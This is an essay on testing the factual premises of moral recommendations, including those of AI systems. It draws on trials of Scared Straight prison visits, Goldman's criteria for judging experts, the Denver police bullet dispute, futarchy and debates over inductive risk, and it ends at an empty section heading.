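# Checking the factual premises of AI moral recommendations

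## Why part of a moral recommendation can be tested

A moral recommendation is a statement of what someone ought to do in a given case, with or without reasons. Friends, priests, doctors and hospital ethics committees make them, and so do AI systems when a user asks whether to report a colleague or move a parent into a care home. These recommendations usually rest partly on values and partly on claims about the world, such as what an action will cause, how likely a harm is, and how the people involved will react. Other people can test the claims about the world by writing down what the adviser expects and comparing it with what happens. It is harder to determine how much the results tell us about the rest of the advice.

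Prison visits for teenagers are a useful case because nearly everyone wanted less teenage crime, but the belief that the visits would reduce it turned out to be wrong. The visits became famous in the 1970s through Scared Straight, a programme at a New Jersey prison where inmates serving life sentences met groups of teenagers who had broken the law or seemed likely to. The inmates were aggressive and often exaggerated their stories of rape and murder in prison. The theory was that teenagers who had seen prison up close would try to stay out of it. In 1979 a television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit, a success rate of 94%. More than 30 jurisdictions soon had their own version, including one in Maryland that cost less than a dollar per participant.

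The prison visits did not reduce reoffending. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, gathered every trial they could find that had assigned teenagers to a prison visit or to no programme at random, or nearly so (one trial used odd and even court file numbers). They found nine, from eight American states, dating from 1967 to 1992, with 946 participants in all. Seven gave the share of each group that offended again. Across those seven trials combined, the odds of a new offence were 1.72 times as high among the teenagers who had gone on the visit (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.62). If 30% of teenagers left alone would offend again, that odds ratio implies that about 42% of those sent to the prison would.

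The worst result came from New Jersey itself, where the criminologist James Finckenauer followed 82 teenagers for six months. He found new offences among 41% of those who had gone inside the prison, against 11% of the controls. His trial was flawed because three of the eleven agencies that referred the teenagers had not followed the random assignment. Excluding the trial lowers the pooled odds ratio to 1.47, which is still above 1 (the interval runs from 1.03 to 2.11). The problem with the documentary's 94% is that the film had no comparison group. In Finckenauer's trial, 89% of the teenagers who did not visit the prison also avoided new offences, and over six months rather than three. This comparison is rough, because some of his participants had no record to begin with.

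The programme remained popular despite this. In an Illinois trial, the police had new contact with 17% of the visitors and 12% of the controls, a difference that could be due to chance, and the teenagers, parents and teachers surveyed supported the programme unanimously. In California, 81% of the visitors were rearrested within a year, compared with 67% of the controls. According to Petrosino and colleagues, California responded by ending the evaluation and keeping the programme.

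How much harm the visits do is less settled than that pooled figure suggests. Van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency*, reanalysed the field using 13 controlled studies with 1,536 participants, all from the same decades. They included later follow-ups, which the earlier review had left out, and counted attitudes and self-reported offending as well as official records. Overall they found no significant effect (a standardised difference of 0.10, where positive numbers favour the programme). Attitudes to crime improved (0.46), but delinquency apparently changed little (−0.02). Some of the gap between the two reviews comes from the choice of outcomes, since self-report measures gave more favourable results (0.32) than official records did (−0.06).

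So nobody has shown that the visits deter crime, and analyses disagree about whether they cause it. Some people defend the visits as good for the inmates, who get a chance to do something useful. That defence works only if the teenagers come to no harm, so it also depends on whether the visits cause crime.

Written out as an argument, the original case for the visits looks like this:

- Keeping teenagers out of crime is worth giving them a frightening afternoon.
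- A prison visit makes a teenager less likely to commit crimes.
- So courts ought to send teenagers at risk on these visits.

The line about what is worth a frightening afternoon is an evaluative premise: a claim about what matters, how much it matters, or what is forbidden or owed. The line about what a visit does is a factual premise: a claim in the support of a recommendation that observation could count for or against. Nine trials bore on the factual premise and left it without support. They did nothing to the evaluative premise, and no reoffending rate could have. Someone can go on believing it today and simply look for a programme that works. (Few real recommendations arrive sorted into lines like these, and separating the two kinds of premise takes a method of its own.)

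The split matters for anyone who takes moral advice on trust. Philosophers, including McGrath (2011) in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, treat two kinds of moral deference very differently. In impure moral deference, a person accepts a moral view because the adviser knows facts she lacks. For example, a magistrate who has never heard of the trials of prison visits for children might stop ordering the visits because a criminologist tells her they are wrong. This is about as ordinary as asking a pharmacist which pills not to mix. In pure moral deference, the person already knows the relevant facts but adopts the adviser's moral judgment anyway. A magistrate who has read every trial and knows as much about the visits as her adviser might still be unable to decide whether it is acceptable to terrify one child for the sake of strangers' safety, and so accept the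 adviser's answer simply because the adviser gave it. Many people find this odd, even if they cannot say why.

### How laypeople check an expert

Deferring to someone is sensible only if there is some way to tell that the person knows more. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can tell which of two supposed experts knows more when they disagree and she has no opinion of her own. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, the opinions of people who assess experts (including diplomas), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

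Most of these ways of judging experts are less reliable than they look. A layperson usually can't judge the premises of a technical argument. At best she can notice that one side keeps answering objections and the other doesn't, and a well-coached speaker can fake some of that. Counting the experts who agree helps only if they are to some degree independent, since a guru's thousand obedient followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Diplomas have a related weakness, because examiners pass candidates who share their methods and basic beliefs. Experts' interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. But evidence that one expert has a motive for bias does not show that a rival knows the answer.

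That leaves the past record, which Goldman thinks may be the layperson's best evidence. To grade someone's old answers, laypeople need to know the right ones, and Goldman points out that they can sometimes learn them later. He calls claims esoteric when only experts can assess them and exoteric when anyone can, and the same claim can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today only people with the right training can say whether there will be one, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see. If someone keeps making esoteric claims that turn out true once everyone can check them, laypeople can conclude that she has some method they lack, even if they don't know what it is.

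This kind of check works for repairs and cures as well as for predictions about the sky. An untrained person can't say which treatment will fix a broken air conditioner or cure a sick patient, but can watch someone apply the treatment and see what happens. Goldman adds that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones, which is the comparison the Scared Straight documentary left out. Success is also unlikely to be luck when the expert has to pick one medicine out of tens of thousands. Goldman admits that the check has limits, since a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. But once laypeople have verified a few experts directly, they have some reason to trust the people those experts trained or vouch for.

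Unlike the other kinds of evidence, records can also show that a whole field is unreliable. Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, gives the example of the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert on personality because the shape of a skull doesn't reveal it. Gall had followers and arguments, but he could not have had a long run of correct predictions. Grundmann's opposite example is the mathematician Ramanujan, who could see the correct solutions to very hard problems without having proofs of them. Grundmann says laypeople should still have deferred to him because he was so reliable. If that is right, a good record can justify trust in a source that cannot explain its answers. This is a large part of why the idea appeals to people thinking about AI systems, whose inner workings users cannot inspect.

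### Why a moral adviser is harder to check

Moral expertise seems to have no independent check like the day of the eclipse, when laypeople can find out whether the astronomer was right without using astronomy or already having an opinion. To find out whether a moral adviser was right, they have to consult their own moral judgement or somebody else's. Someone who checks the adviser's verdicts against her own will end up trusting the advisers who agree with her, and she will mark an adviser wrong in exactly the cases where the adviser saw something she had missed. McGrath argues that this lack of an independent check is part of why taking a moral expert's word seems odder than taking an astronomer's. The oddness is a puzzle for moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks of them. If there are such facts, some people are presumably better than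 others at finding them, and taking their word ought to be no odder than taking an astronomer's.

Goldman's other kinds of evidence do not solve this problem. A layperson can follow a moral argument more easily than a proof in astronomy, but when two advisers start from different values, she can understand both arguments and still not know whose starting point is correct. Agreement among moral advisers may come from a shared upbringing or graduate training. There is no accepted licence for moral judgement, and if someone set one up, the examiners would first need to show that they were qualified. Evidence of bias can give her a reason to discount one adviser, but it can't show that the other is an expert. Together, these points make a strong case that none of the five kinds of evidence can identify moral experts, even though each helps at least somewhat in other fields.

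Philosophers call this the credentials problem. Only people who lack moral expertise need to look for an expert, but they don't know enough to tell whether advice on a complicated case is correct, so they can't tell whether the adviser is an expert. Even if there were dozens of moral experts, the people who need them would have no way of finding them.

There is also no neutral test for moral expertise. Cholbi traces the controversy over such expertise to two conditions, one epistemic (roughly, what an expert has to know) and one testimonial (roughly, how an expert can pass it on to others), and argues that neither is independent of moral theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian would therefore set different tests, and a candidate could pass one and fail the other.

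*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a less pessimistic explanation of why moral deference looks suspicious: deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to know than oneself, is suspicious on any subject, and in morality the other person usually seems to be a peer. If this explanation is right, the suspicion should fade given evidence that an adviser is better placed. The credentials problem is a reason to doubt that such evidence can be found.

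Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) argue in *Artificial moral experts* that ordinary people aren't complete novices in morality, since everyone has had a lifetime of practice and most people can recognise a good argument. If experts disagree, people can consult several, as patients do with doctors. The paper also takes a broader view of the moral expert's role. An expert need not give verdicts and may do better to point out considerations that a person has overlooked, then leave the decision to that person. Rodríguez-López and Rueda argue that some AI systems could qualify as moral experts in this sense, and their example is SocrAI, a dialogue assistant that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed.

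Rodríguez-López and Rueda's suggestions for identifying an expert are less convincing as they stand. One is to check how often the candidate answers moral questions correctly, but that requires an agreed answer key, and the lack of one was the original problem. The other is to look at how people who followed the candidate's advice are doing, which is more promising because much of this can be observed. For example, anyone can find out whether the teenager who went on the prison visit is now in prison. But Rodríguez-López and Rueda also want to know whether people's moral lives have improved. An observer has to use her own values to judge that, so the only part of the test an outsider can run is checking what the advice caused.

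### From good forecasts to good advice

Adam Ford's essay *More Moral than Us* presents the proposal in its simplest form, which is that an AI system earns trust in its moral judgement by reliably predicting the consequences of actions. This is attractive given the credentials problem, because nobody has to score a moral verdict directly. Laypeople can't assess the system's claims about consequences when it makes them, but they can later check those claims against what happened. The system builds a reputation this way, as Goldman's astronomer does.

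Suppose such a system has a good track record, meaning that its predictions were fixed before the outcomes were known and scored well under a rule set in advance. Trusting its factual premises in new cases of the same sort is then uncontroversial. The cases must be of the same sort because, as Grundmann stresses, expertise is specific to a domain, and a good record on elections is little evidence of accuracy about crime programmes. Within its domain, such a record is as good a reason for belief as laypeople ever get. A county official in 1979 who knew a forecaster with a long run of correct predictions about crime programmes would have had good grounds for believing that forecaster over a television documentary. Her deference would have been impure, since it concerned facts, so approving of it requires no theory of moral expertise.

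The disputed step is from accurate facts to trusting the verdict. In the Scared Straight case, this step looks harmless because everyone wanted less crime and the only open question was what the visits did. When people agree on the aim, whoever has the facts right has the better recommendation. Cases like this may be fairly common. Rodríguez-López and Rueda point out that moral disagreements are sometimes more about facts than about values. Even an adviser with good values will tend to give bad advice if its facts are wrong, so accuracy removes at least one source of error.

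The step looks much weaker when values differ. In 2001, guards at a Washington, D.C. jail strip-searched students who had come on a tour, apparently without the administrators' knowledge. The guards reasoned that this was a sound way to turn children's lives around and cited the supposed success of Scared Straight. Two AI systems with excellent forecasting records might both predict that such searches would cut reoffending by a fifth, although the trials give no reason to expect this. One system recommends the searches, while the other rejects them on the ground that nobody may do this to a child, whatever the effect on crime. If the two systems have always made the same predictions, their records cannot support one recommendation over the other.

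A defender of the proposal can reply that the example is contrived, since real advisers do not come in pairs matched on every forecast. The habits that lead to accurate predictions, such as taking inconvenient evidence seriously, may also lead to better values. The guards in Washington, for example, were also wrong about the facts. But a successful swindler is very good at predicting how people will react. The dispute therefore depends on how often the advisers people might consult who are accurate about facts also have sound values. We need some probability theory to work out how strong that link must be before a record of correct forecasts should change anyone's confidence in a verdict.

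## Separating the factual premises from the value judgements

An adviser can build a track record only from claims that someone can score, and ordinary moral advice contains hardly any. Suppose a court offers a 15-year-old boy a prison visit, and his mother asks an AI system whether she should agree. The system says she should, because a boy like hers needs a shock before it is too late, the visit is cheap and harmless, and a parent's first duty is to keep her child out of prison. Nobody could mark that answer right or wrong a year later, because it gives no probabilities or dates and mixes claims about the boy with claims about what a parent owes him.

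Official risk reports have the same problem. In 1994, a committee reviewing the US National Academy of Sciences' risk studies complained that recent ones had blurred the line between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. According to Shrader-Frechette, in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts*, the committee wanted reports to state which conclusions rested on facts and which on values. To do this, an author needs some way of telling the two apart.

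### Taking the advice apart

The procedure starts with a list of every premise that the advice needs, including the ones the adviser left out. For the mother it might look like this:

1. Without the visit, the boy will probably offend again.
2. The visit makes that less likely.
3. The visit does not harm him.
4. The visit is cheap.
5. A parent's first duty is to keep her child out of prison.
6. It is acceptable to frighten a child for his own good.
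7. Nothing else on offer would work better.

The system never stated the last two, but the advice depends on them. If a football club would keep the boy out of trouble just as well, his mother has no reason to send him to a prison.

The next step is to test each line by asking whether people could still dispute it after agreeing on everything that anyone could observe. If two people had complete records of every teenager who went on a visit and every similar teenager who stayed at home, they would have nothing left to argue about on line 2, so it is a factual premise. They could still disagree about line 6, so it is evaluative. Line 4 needs splitting because what a visit costs is a fact, but whether that is cheap depends on what else the money could buy and how much that matters. Line 3 is a mixed claim, meaning an empirical claim with a term whose definition depends on a value judgement.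 Two people can agree that the boy slept badly for a month but disagree about whether bad sleep after a deserved fright counts as harm.

The test is whether anything would be left to dispute, not whether people would stop arguing, since often they wouldn't. The legal scholars Kahan and Braman point out that factual disagreement about the death penalty, gun control and environmental law follows racial, religious and ideological lines. The division remains after researchers control for education, and it exists even among experts in measuring what policies do. So a long and bitter argument over line 2 is poor evidence that line 2 is about values.

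The last step is to rewrite each factual premise as a question that somebody can settle. For example, "A prison visit makes a teenager less likely to commit crimes" could become "Among 14- to 17-year-olds referred by the county's juvenile court in the first half of 2027, will those assigned by lottery to one prison visit have a lower rate of new recorded offences after twelve months than those assigned to no programme, according to the court's records on 1 September 2028?" The wording is clumsy, but each part rules out a way of avoiding the answer.

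| Part | In this question | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One visit to the county prison | The adviser says afterwards that this was the wrong kind of visit |
| Comparison | No programme, with a lottery deciding who goes | A success rate looks impressive although it would have been as high anyway |
| Population | 14- to 17-year-olds whom the court refers in the first half of 2027 | The count includes teenagers who were never likely to offend |
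| Outcome measure | Share with a new recorded offence within twelve months | The adviser switches from offences to attitudes when the offences disappoint |
| Date | 1 September 2028 | Everyone keeps waiting for better numbers |
| Source | The court's records | The two sides bring different counts |

The adviser answers with a probability, say 20%, and that claim can count for or against the adviser. The question is about a group because the mother's son will either go or stay at home, and she will never see how the other choice would have turned out.

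The wording still doesn't say how large a difference must be, so a difference of a single teenager would count as "lower". The problem is worse for premises that deny an effect, such as line 3. In *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, Mazur (1981) notes how hard it is to demonstrate that an effect is absent. In his example, an opponent of apple juice claims that drinking five gallons a year is harmful. The juice's defenders can test for one kind of harm after another without ever ruling out harm altogether. Naming the harm and the smallest amount of it that counts solves the problem, for example "the visits will not raise the share of teenagers with weekly nightmares by more than three percentage points". Choosing three points is a small value judgement, but readers can now see that it has been made.

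Separating facts from values could go on indefinitely, since a philosopher can find a value in nearly any sentence. Mazur developed his procedure with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, and they tried it on a dispute over power lines. They required removing only the blatant value statements, which seems right for advice as well. The aim is to state some premises so that we can correct them by observation. A trace of value in the wording matters only if people who disagree about the value would also disagree about how to settle the question.

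### Where facts and values enter the sum

Expected utility shows how the two kinds of premise work together. For each action, one multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds up the results:

*expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action × value of the outcome)*

Suppose the mother counts a new offence as −100 and the frightening afternoon as −2, in arbitrary units. If the boy has a 30% chance of offending again without the visit, staying at home scores −30. An adviser who expects the visit to cut that chance to 25% gets −25 − 2 = −27 and recommends going. An adviser who expects it to raise the chance to 42%, as the pooled trials would imply, gets −42 − 2 = −44 and recommends staying at home. The two advisers have the same values, and court records could show whose forecast was better.

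If the forecast stays at 25% but another mother counts the fright as −8, her total for the visit is −33, so she keeps her son at home. No record could show that she made a mistake. In general, the visit is the better choice only if it reduces the chance of offending by more than the harm of the fright divided by the harm of an offence. In this case a forecaster can help estimate the reduction, but the ratio has to come from someone's values.

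The choice of which outcomes to include and the decision to add them all up are easy to miss because they don't appear as numbers in the calculation. Adding them up assumes that a large enough benefit can make up for any harm. Many people reject that assumption when the harm falls on a child who has not agreed to bear it.

### The Denver police bullets

The best-known attempt to settle a real dispute this way concerned the Denver police's choice of bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman reported it in *Science* in 1976, and *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) retells it at length. In 1974 the police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets because, they said, people they had shot could too often shoot back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet that flattens on impact. Its supporters said it would stop people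 more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that these were just outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which cause far worse injuries. The city held public hearings, and both sides sought ballistics experts.

Everyone was arguing for or against a particular bullet, so nobody had to say what a police bullet ought to do. The policymakers ended up as amateur ballistics experts, and the ballistics experts as amateur policymakers. Hammond and Adelman gave each group its own job back. They worked out from the policymakers which properties of a bullet mattered to them, and arrived at three:

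- stopping effectiveness, meaning the probability that a person hit in the torso could not return fire
- the probability of serious injury
- the probability of harm to bystanders

The ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each of these. The policymakers could not agree on how much weight each property should get, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. In outline, with the two dangers turned round so that a higher rating is better, the formula was:

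*score = ⅓ × stopping effectiveness + ⅓ × safety from serious injury + ⅓ × safety of bystanders*

This led them to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the round-nosed one and was less likely to threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than either the round-nosed bullet or the one the police had recommended. The city council and all the other parties accepted it, and the police began using it.

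The facts settled more of this dispute than the weights did. The disputants had treated stopping power and injury as more or less the same thing, but the experts' ratings distinguished them. Stopping power depends largely on how wide the entry wound is, while serious injury and danger to bystanders depend on how far the bullet penetrates. The new bullet was rated better than the old one on all three properties, so no choice of weights could favour the old one. Dawes adds in a footnote that only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier. For every other bullet, some rival was better on either stopping power or harm and at least as good on the other, so any sensible weights would have led to one of the eight.

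In the Denver exercise, the policymakers never agreed on weights, and the equal weights were the psychologists' idea. Still, one lesson Adelman later drew from the exercise was that policymakers should be responsible for the value judgements and technical experts for the factual ones, with an analytical method to combine the two. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) report this in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*.

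Equal weights weren't neutral either. The ratings for injury and for bystanders rose and fell almost exactly together, so the formula came close to counting one property twice. Suppose one bullet scores 90 for stopping power and 40 on each of the two safety ratings, while a second scores 55 for stopping power and 65 on each safety rating. With three equal weights, the second bullet wins by 61.7 to 56.7. If someone merges the two safety ratings into one and again uses equal weights, the first bullet wins by 65 to 60, even though none of the bullets' ratings have changed.

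Dawes has a more comforting result about weights. He shows that in many prediction tasks rough weights do nearly as well as the best ones. He concludes that the skill lies in picking the right variables, since after that anyone who can do a sum will predict fairly well. If two properties X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80, so people who weight them in opposite ways will rank most options similarly. But this requires that the properties not be negatively correlated, and in moral dilemmas getting more of one good thing often means getting less of another. If X and Y correlate at −0.8, the correlation between the two weighted sums falls to exactly zero. Denver avoided this problem because a bullet that was good on one count could also be good on the others.

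One advantage of a formula over asking people for their verdicts is that it applies the same weights every time. In the experiments by Berndt Brehmer that Dhami and Mumpower describe, pairs of people who had learned different ways of weighing evidence tried to agree on a series of problems. Their ways of weighing moved closer together, but they kept disagreeing because each of them applied the new approach inconsistently. This inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than the remaining difference in approach. People with different weights can also give the same answers, as long as the things they care about usually go together. So agreement or disagreement over verdicts is a poor guide to whether two advisers share values, which is a reason to write out the premises even when everybody seems to agree.

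### Two designs that build in the split

Hammond and Adelman separated facts from values in a dispute that was already under way. Others have proposed institutions that would keep the two apart from the start. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson describes a form of government he calls futarchy. Elected representatives define how to measure national welfare and oversee the measurement after the fact, and speculators bet on which policies will raise it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson says democracy aggregates both values and information. He thinks it aggregates information badly, and he wants to replace only that part.

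The markets work by conditional bets. For each proposed policy, traders buy and sell an asset that pays out according to the future level of the welfare measure. One market calls off its trades if the policy is not adopted, and another calls them off if it is. If the asset trades at 103 on the condition that the policy goes ahead and at 100 on the condition that it doesn't, the traders expect more welfare with the policy, and it becomes law. A legislature in 1979 could have put youth crime into the welfare measure and let people bet on it with and without prison visits. (Decision markets also have incentive problems that can separate these prices from the real effect of a policy.)

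Voters have to put all their values into the welfare measure before the betting starts. They could define welfare as economic output during the next four years or the next thirty, or as happiness measured in a large survey. The same traders with the same beliefs might favour quite different policies depending on the definition. Anything the measure omits, such as the dignity of a frightened teenager, counts for nothing unless someone amends the measure.

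A similar division of labour appears in AI safety. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose a "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain and predict rather than pursue goals. It could act as a guardrail for another AI system by estimating the probability that a proposed action will lead to harm. The guardrail would reject the action if that probability crossed a threshold. The Scientist AI would supply the factual estimate, leaving people to set the threshold.

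The scheme has some trouble with far-fetched scenarios. To estimate the chance of harm in a scenario, the system divides the probability that both the scenario and the harm occur by the probability that the scenario occurs. If the scenario has effectively no chance of occurring, this means dividing by zero, and the answer is undefined. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail could refuse questions whose premise is too improbable, especially if harm could result. A moral adviser built this way might then have to refuse many philosophical thought experiments.

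*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a follow-up from June 2026, defines the threshold using log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability of harm p. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more, compared with withholding it. For example, if the odds of harm are 1 to 1,000 without the prediction and 2 to 1,000 with it, releasing it raises the log-odds by ln 2, or about 0.69. The guardrail would withhold this prediction if α were 0.5 but release it if α were 1. The proposal sets a separate limit on the added risk from the whole deployment, because many individually acceptable predictions can add up to an unacceptable risk.

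Before anyone argues over an acceptable level of risk, they have to choose a scale for measuring it, and that choice is itself a value judgement. A rise of 0.69 in the log-odds takes a risk from one in a billion to two in a billion, or from 10% to about 18%. For one specific catastrophe with a stable baseline, this hardly matters, because a bigger rise in log-odds always means a bigger rise in probability. In everyday moral advice, the baselines vary a great deal, and few people would treat those two increases as equally serious. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a different scale for the misuse of AI systems, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It bases the limit on expected harm and separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds. On that scale, the rise to 18% is vastly worse.

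People also have to decide what counts as harm, and what to do when silence is dangerous. *Safety from Honesty* acknowledges that the threshold needs separate analysis in contexts where abstaining carries its own risk. A lot of moral advice is given in such contexts. The mother has to answer the court either way, and an adviser's refusal to comment on prison visits does not by itself keep her son safe.

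### Verdicts that rest on rights and duties

The examples of bullets, welfare measures and harm thresholds suit people who judge actions by their results, but people who judge by rights or duties need facts too. Someone who thinks nobody may put a child through a prison visit without a parent's consent will want to know whether the mother consented, what the court told her beforehand, whether the boy could leave halfway through, and whether a refusal would have meant a harsher sentence. Most of these questions are about the past, and documents or witnesses can settle them. The rewritten question still needs a source and a date, but usually doesn't need a comparison group.

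People also need forecasts to apply some duties. Many people think it wrong to impose a serious risk on someone who hasn't agreed to it, but acceptable to impose a tiny one, since otherwise nobody could drive a car. We have to estimate the chance that an inmate will assault a visitor to apply that rule to the visits. Others think that high enough stakes override a right, so they need to know how high the stakes are.

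Fewer facts tend to decide a case under a strict moral view. Someone who rejects the Washington strip searches whatever their effect on crime needs to know only that the guards searched the students and why. An adviser who reasons like this could be very bad at predicting reoffending without judging the case any worse. A predictive record is therefore least useful for assessing the strictest moral views, but this doesn't count against them.

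### Words like "cruel" and "well-being"

The separation so far assumes that we can tell a description from an evaluation. Critics say that values enter factual claims more deeply than this allows. *Values in Social Science* distinguishes three ways they enter: through the direction of research, the inferences scientists draw, and the language they use.

It is natural to call a prison visit cruel, but the word describes the visit and evaluates it at the same time, which makes the factual claim hard to separate from the value judgement. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts like this one thick, and Hilary Putnam used "cruel" as a prominent example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A historian who writes that a ruler's cruelty provoked a rebellion is making an empirical claim, with evidence for and against it, but is also criticising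 the ruler.

Putnam argues that the word "cruel" cannot be split into a description, such as "causes great suffering", and a condemnation. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused great suffering but were not usually cruel. Someone who sets out to ruin a gifted young person's prospects by leading him into debauchery may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. On this view, nobody could work out which new cases count as cruel without some grasp of why cruelty is bad.

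The mother needs to know what is likely to happen to her son. Putnam may well be right about the meaning of "cruel", but an adviser can tell her this without a value-free synonym for the word. The adviser can say that inmates will scream at him from a few inches away and describe rapes, and that he has perhaps a one in ten chance of nightmares a month later. She can decide for herself whether that is cruel. The adviser could also predict whether most of a panel of parents would call a recording of the visit cruel. That is a good question to score, but it tests knowledge of how people react.

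A perceptive adviser may notice cruelty in a detail that no checklist includes, such as an inmate picking out the one boy who is already crying. If the procedure for separating facts from values keeps only claims that fit its format, that observation is lost and the adviser gets no credit for it.

Mixed claims raise a similar difficulty in the sciences. Alexandrova introduced the term in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, with research on well-being, health and freedom in mind. "Unemployment lowers well-being" is an empirical claim that also depends on a value judgement. A researcher has to decide whether well-being means satisfaction with one's life, a surplus of pleasant feelings or something else, and can't settle that with a survey. Alexandrova argues against the usual advice to remove such claims from science and wants principles for using them legitimately.

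One way to remove them is to turn each into a conditional: *if* well-being is life satisfaction, *then* unemployment lowers it. People with different ideas of well-being can all accept that sentence, and observation can test it. This works for keeping score. But nobody can conclude from it that unemployment lowers well-being without accepting the "if", and an adviser who recommends something for the sake of a person's well-being has already accepted one. In the post *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova says that legitimacy depends on making the value judgements openly, including the people they affect and attending to conflicts between values. It doesn't depend on finding the true theory of well-being. For the prison visits, this would mean that the teenagers and their parents have a say in what counts as harm before anyone forecasts it.

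### Does the forecaster already weigh the costs of error?

The argument from inductive risk would apply even if every word had a neutral definition. Its classic statement is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argues that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If accepting a claim means weighing the consequences of error, then an expert who tells a court that "prison visits are safe" has already made a value judgement on the court's behalf.

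Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept hypotheses, and leave the decisions to others. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof could suit them all. A 3% chance that a vaccine contains live virus might be tolerable in a veterinary product but not in one for children, and the scientist would report 3% in either case.

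Mayo (1985) describes the controversy that followed when a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration used the phrase "no proof of unsafety". The phrase is true both of a substance that has passed twenty good studies and of one that nobody has tested. Giving the probability that the substance was unsafe would have been clearer, because it would have distinguished the two cases. But Mayo thinks that values already enter when experts get from the data to an assessment of the hazard, and that experts rarely say so. She therefore considers it an idealisation that experts first assess a hazard without any values and society then evaluates it.

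Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's argument. A scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted that the probability is 3%, and she had to decide that her evidence for that was good enough. Most people grant that social and ethical values may guide the choice of projects and limit what researchers do to human subjects. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that these values also have a role inside scientific reasoning, at least when policy depends on it. In her best-known example, different pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a 1978 study of dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling the borderline cases tumours risks overregulating a chemical, while calling them harmless risks poisoning people. The pathologists make these choices before anyone calculates a probability.

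Jeffrey's reply holds up better for scored forecasts than for laboratory science. Whatever went into the number, observers can later check how often claims given a 3% probability came true. If a forecaster inflates every risk to be safe, they will see that the risks occurred less often than forecast. This check requires enough forecasts and a scoring rule that doesn't reward exaggeration. Designs like the Scientist AI follow Jeffrey closely. The system reports a probability, and judgements about how bad errors would be go into the threshold, where people can debate them.

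Douglas's slides raise a harder problem, because the outcome itself may depend on somebody's judgement. In the prison-visit question, a clerk at the juvenile court has to decide whether a scuffle in a car park counts as a new offence. If clerks are lenient with boys who have completed a programme, the visits will look better than they are, and a forecaster who honestly predicts the boys' behaviour will score worse than one who allows for the clerks' leniency. Naming the source in advance doesn't remove this bias, but it lets critics know whose decisions to check. They can have a second clerk classify the same incidents without knowing who went on the visit.

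### Scoring one premise under several definitions

The practical way to handle a disputed term is to forecast under several definitions instead of looking for the right one. For example, "The visits do not harm teenagers" could become four questions: about new recorded offences, self-reported offences, nightmares after a month, and whether the teenagers wish they had stayed at home. The adviser gives a probability for each before the results come in, then publishes all four results.

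Research on prison visits shows why forecasting under several definitions of harm is useful. Van der Put and colleagues found better results in self-reports than in official records. A forecaster who expected a modest benefit would score well on one measure and badly on the other, so a score based on only one would depend on which one somebody chose. If the forecasts are similar under every definition, the disagreement over the word "harm" makes no difference to this case and people can drop it. If the forecasts differ, the parents know what they disagree about.

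This handles some mixed claims well, but it leaves the mother with a choice that the scores can't settle. If the visits reduce offences but increase nightmares, she still has to decide which matters more, or whether nightmares are a harm at all when they keep a boy out of trouble. Using several definitions also lets an adviser cheat by publishing only the most flattering score, so the rule for combining the scores has to be fixed beforehand. Some ideas may have no usable measure. Four questions about sleep, regret and arrests could all miss what people mean when they say that a visit humiliated a child.

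The hardest problem is the direction of research, which here means the choice of outcomes to predict. An AI system might forecast reoffending, cost and nightmares accurately but never mention that the boy may stop trusting a mother who agreed to the visit. That omission would steer her towards agreeing, even though every forecast was right. In Denver, the three properties described what a bullet does to the person it hits and to bystanders. None of them covered whom the police were likely to shoot, which the minority groups at the hearings had reason to care about, and a better forecast of penetration would not have addressed that.

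A score covers only the questions asked, so it can't penalise an adviser for leaving one out. Critics can catch some omissions by adding their own questions before the forecasting starts, and an adviser's refusal to answer them is itself informative. The list becomes fairer as more people add questions, but it also becomes less likely that anyone has the time or money to settle them all.

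## Finding the premises that decide the verdict

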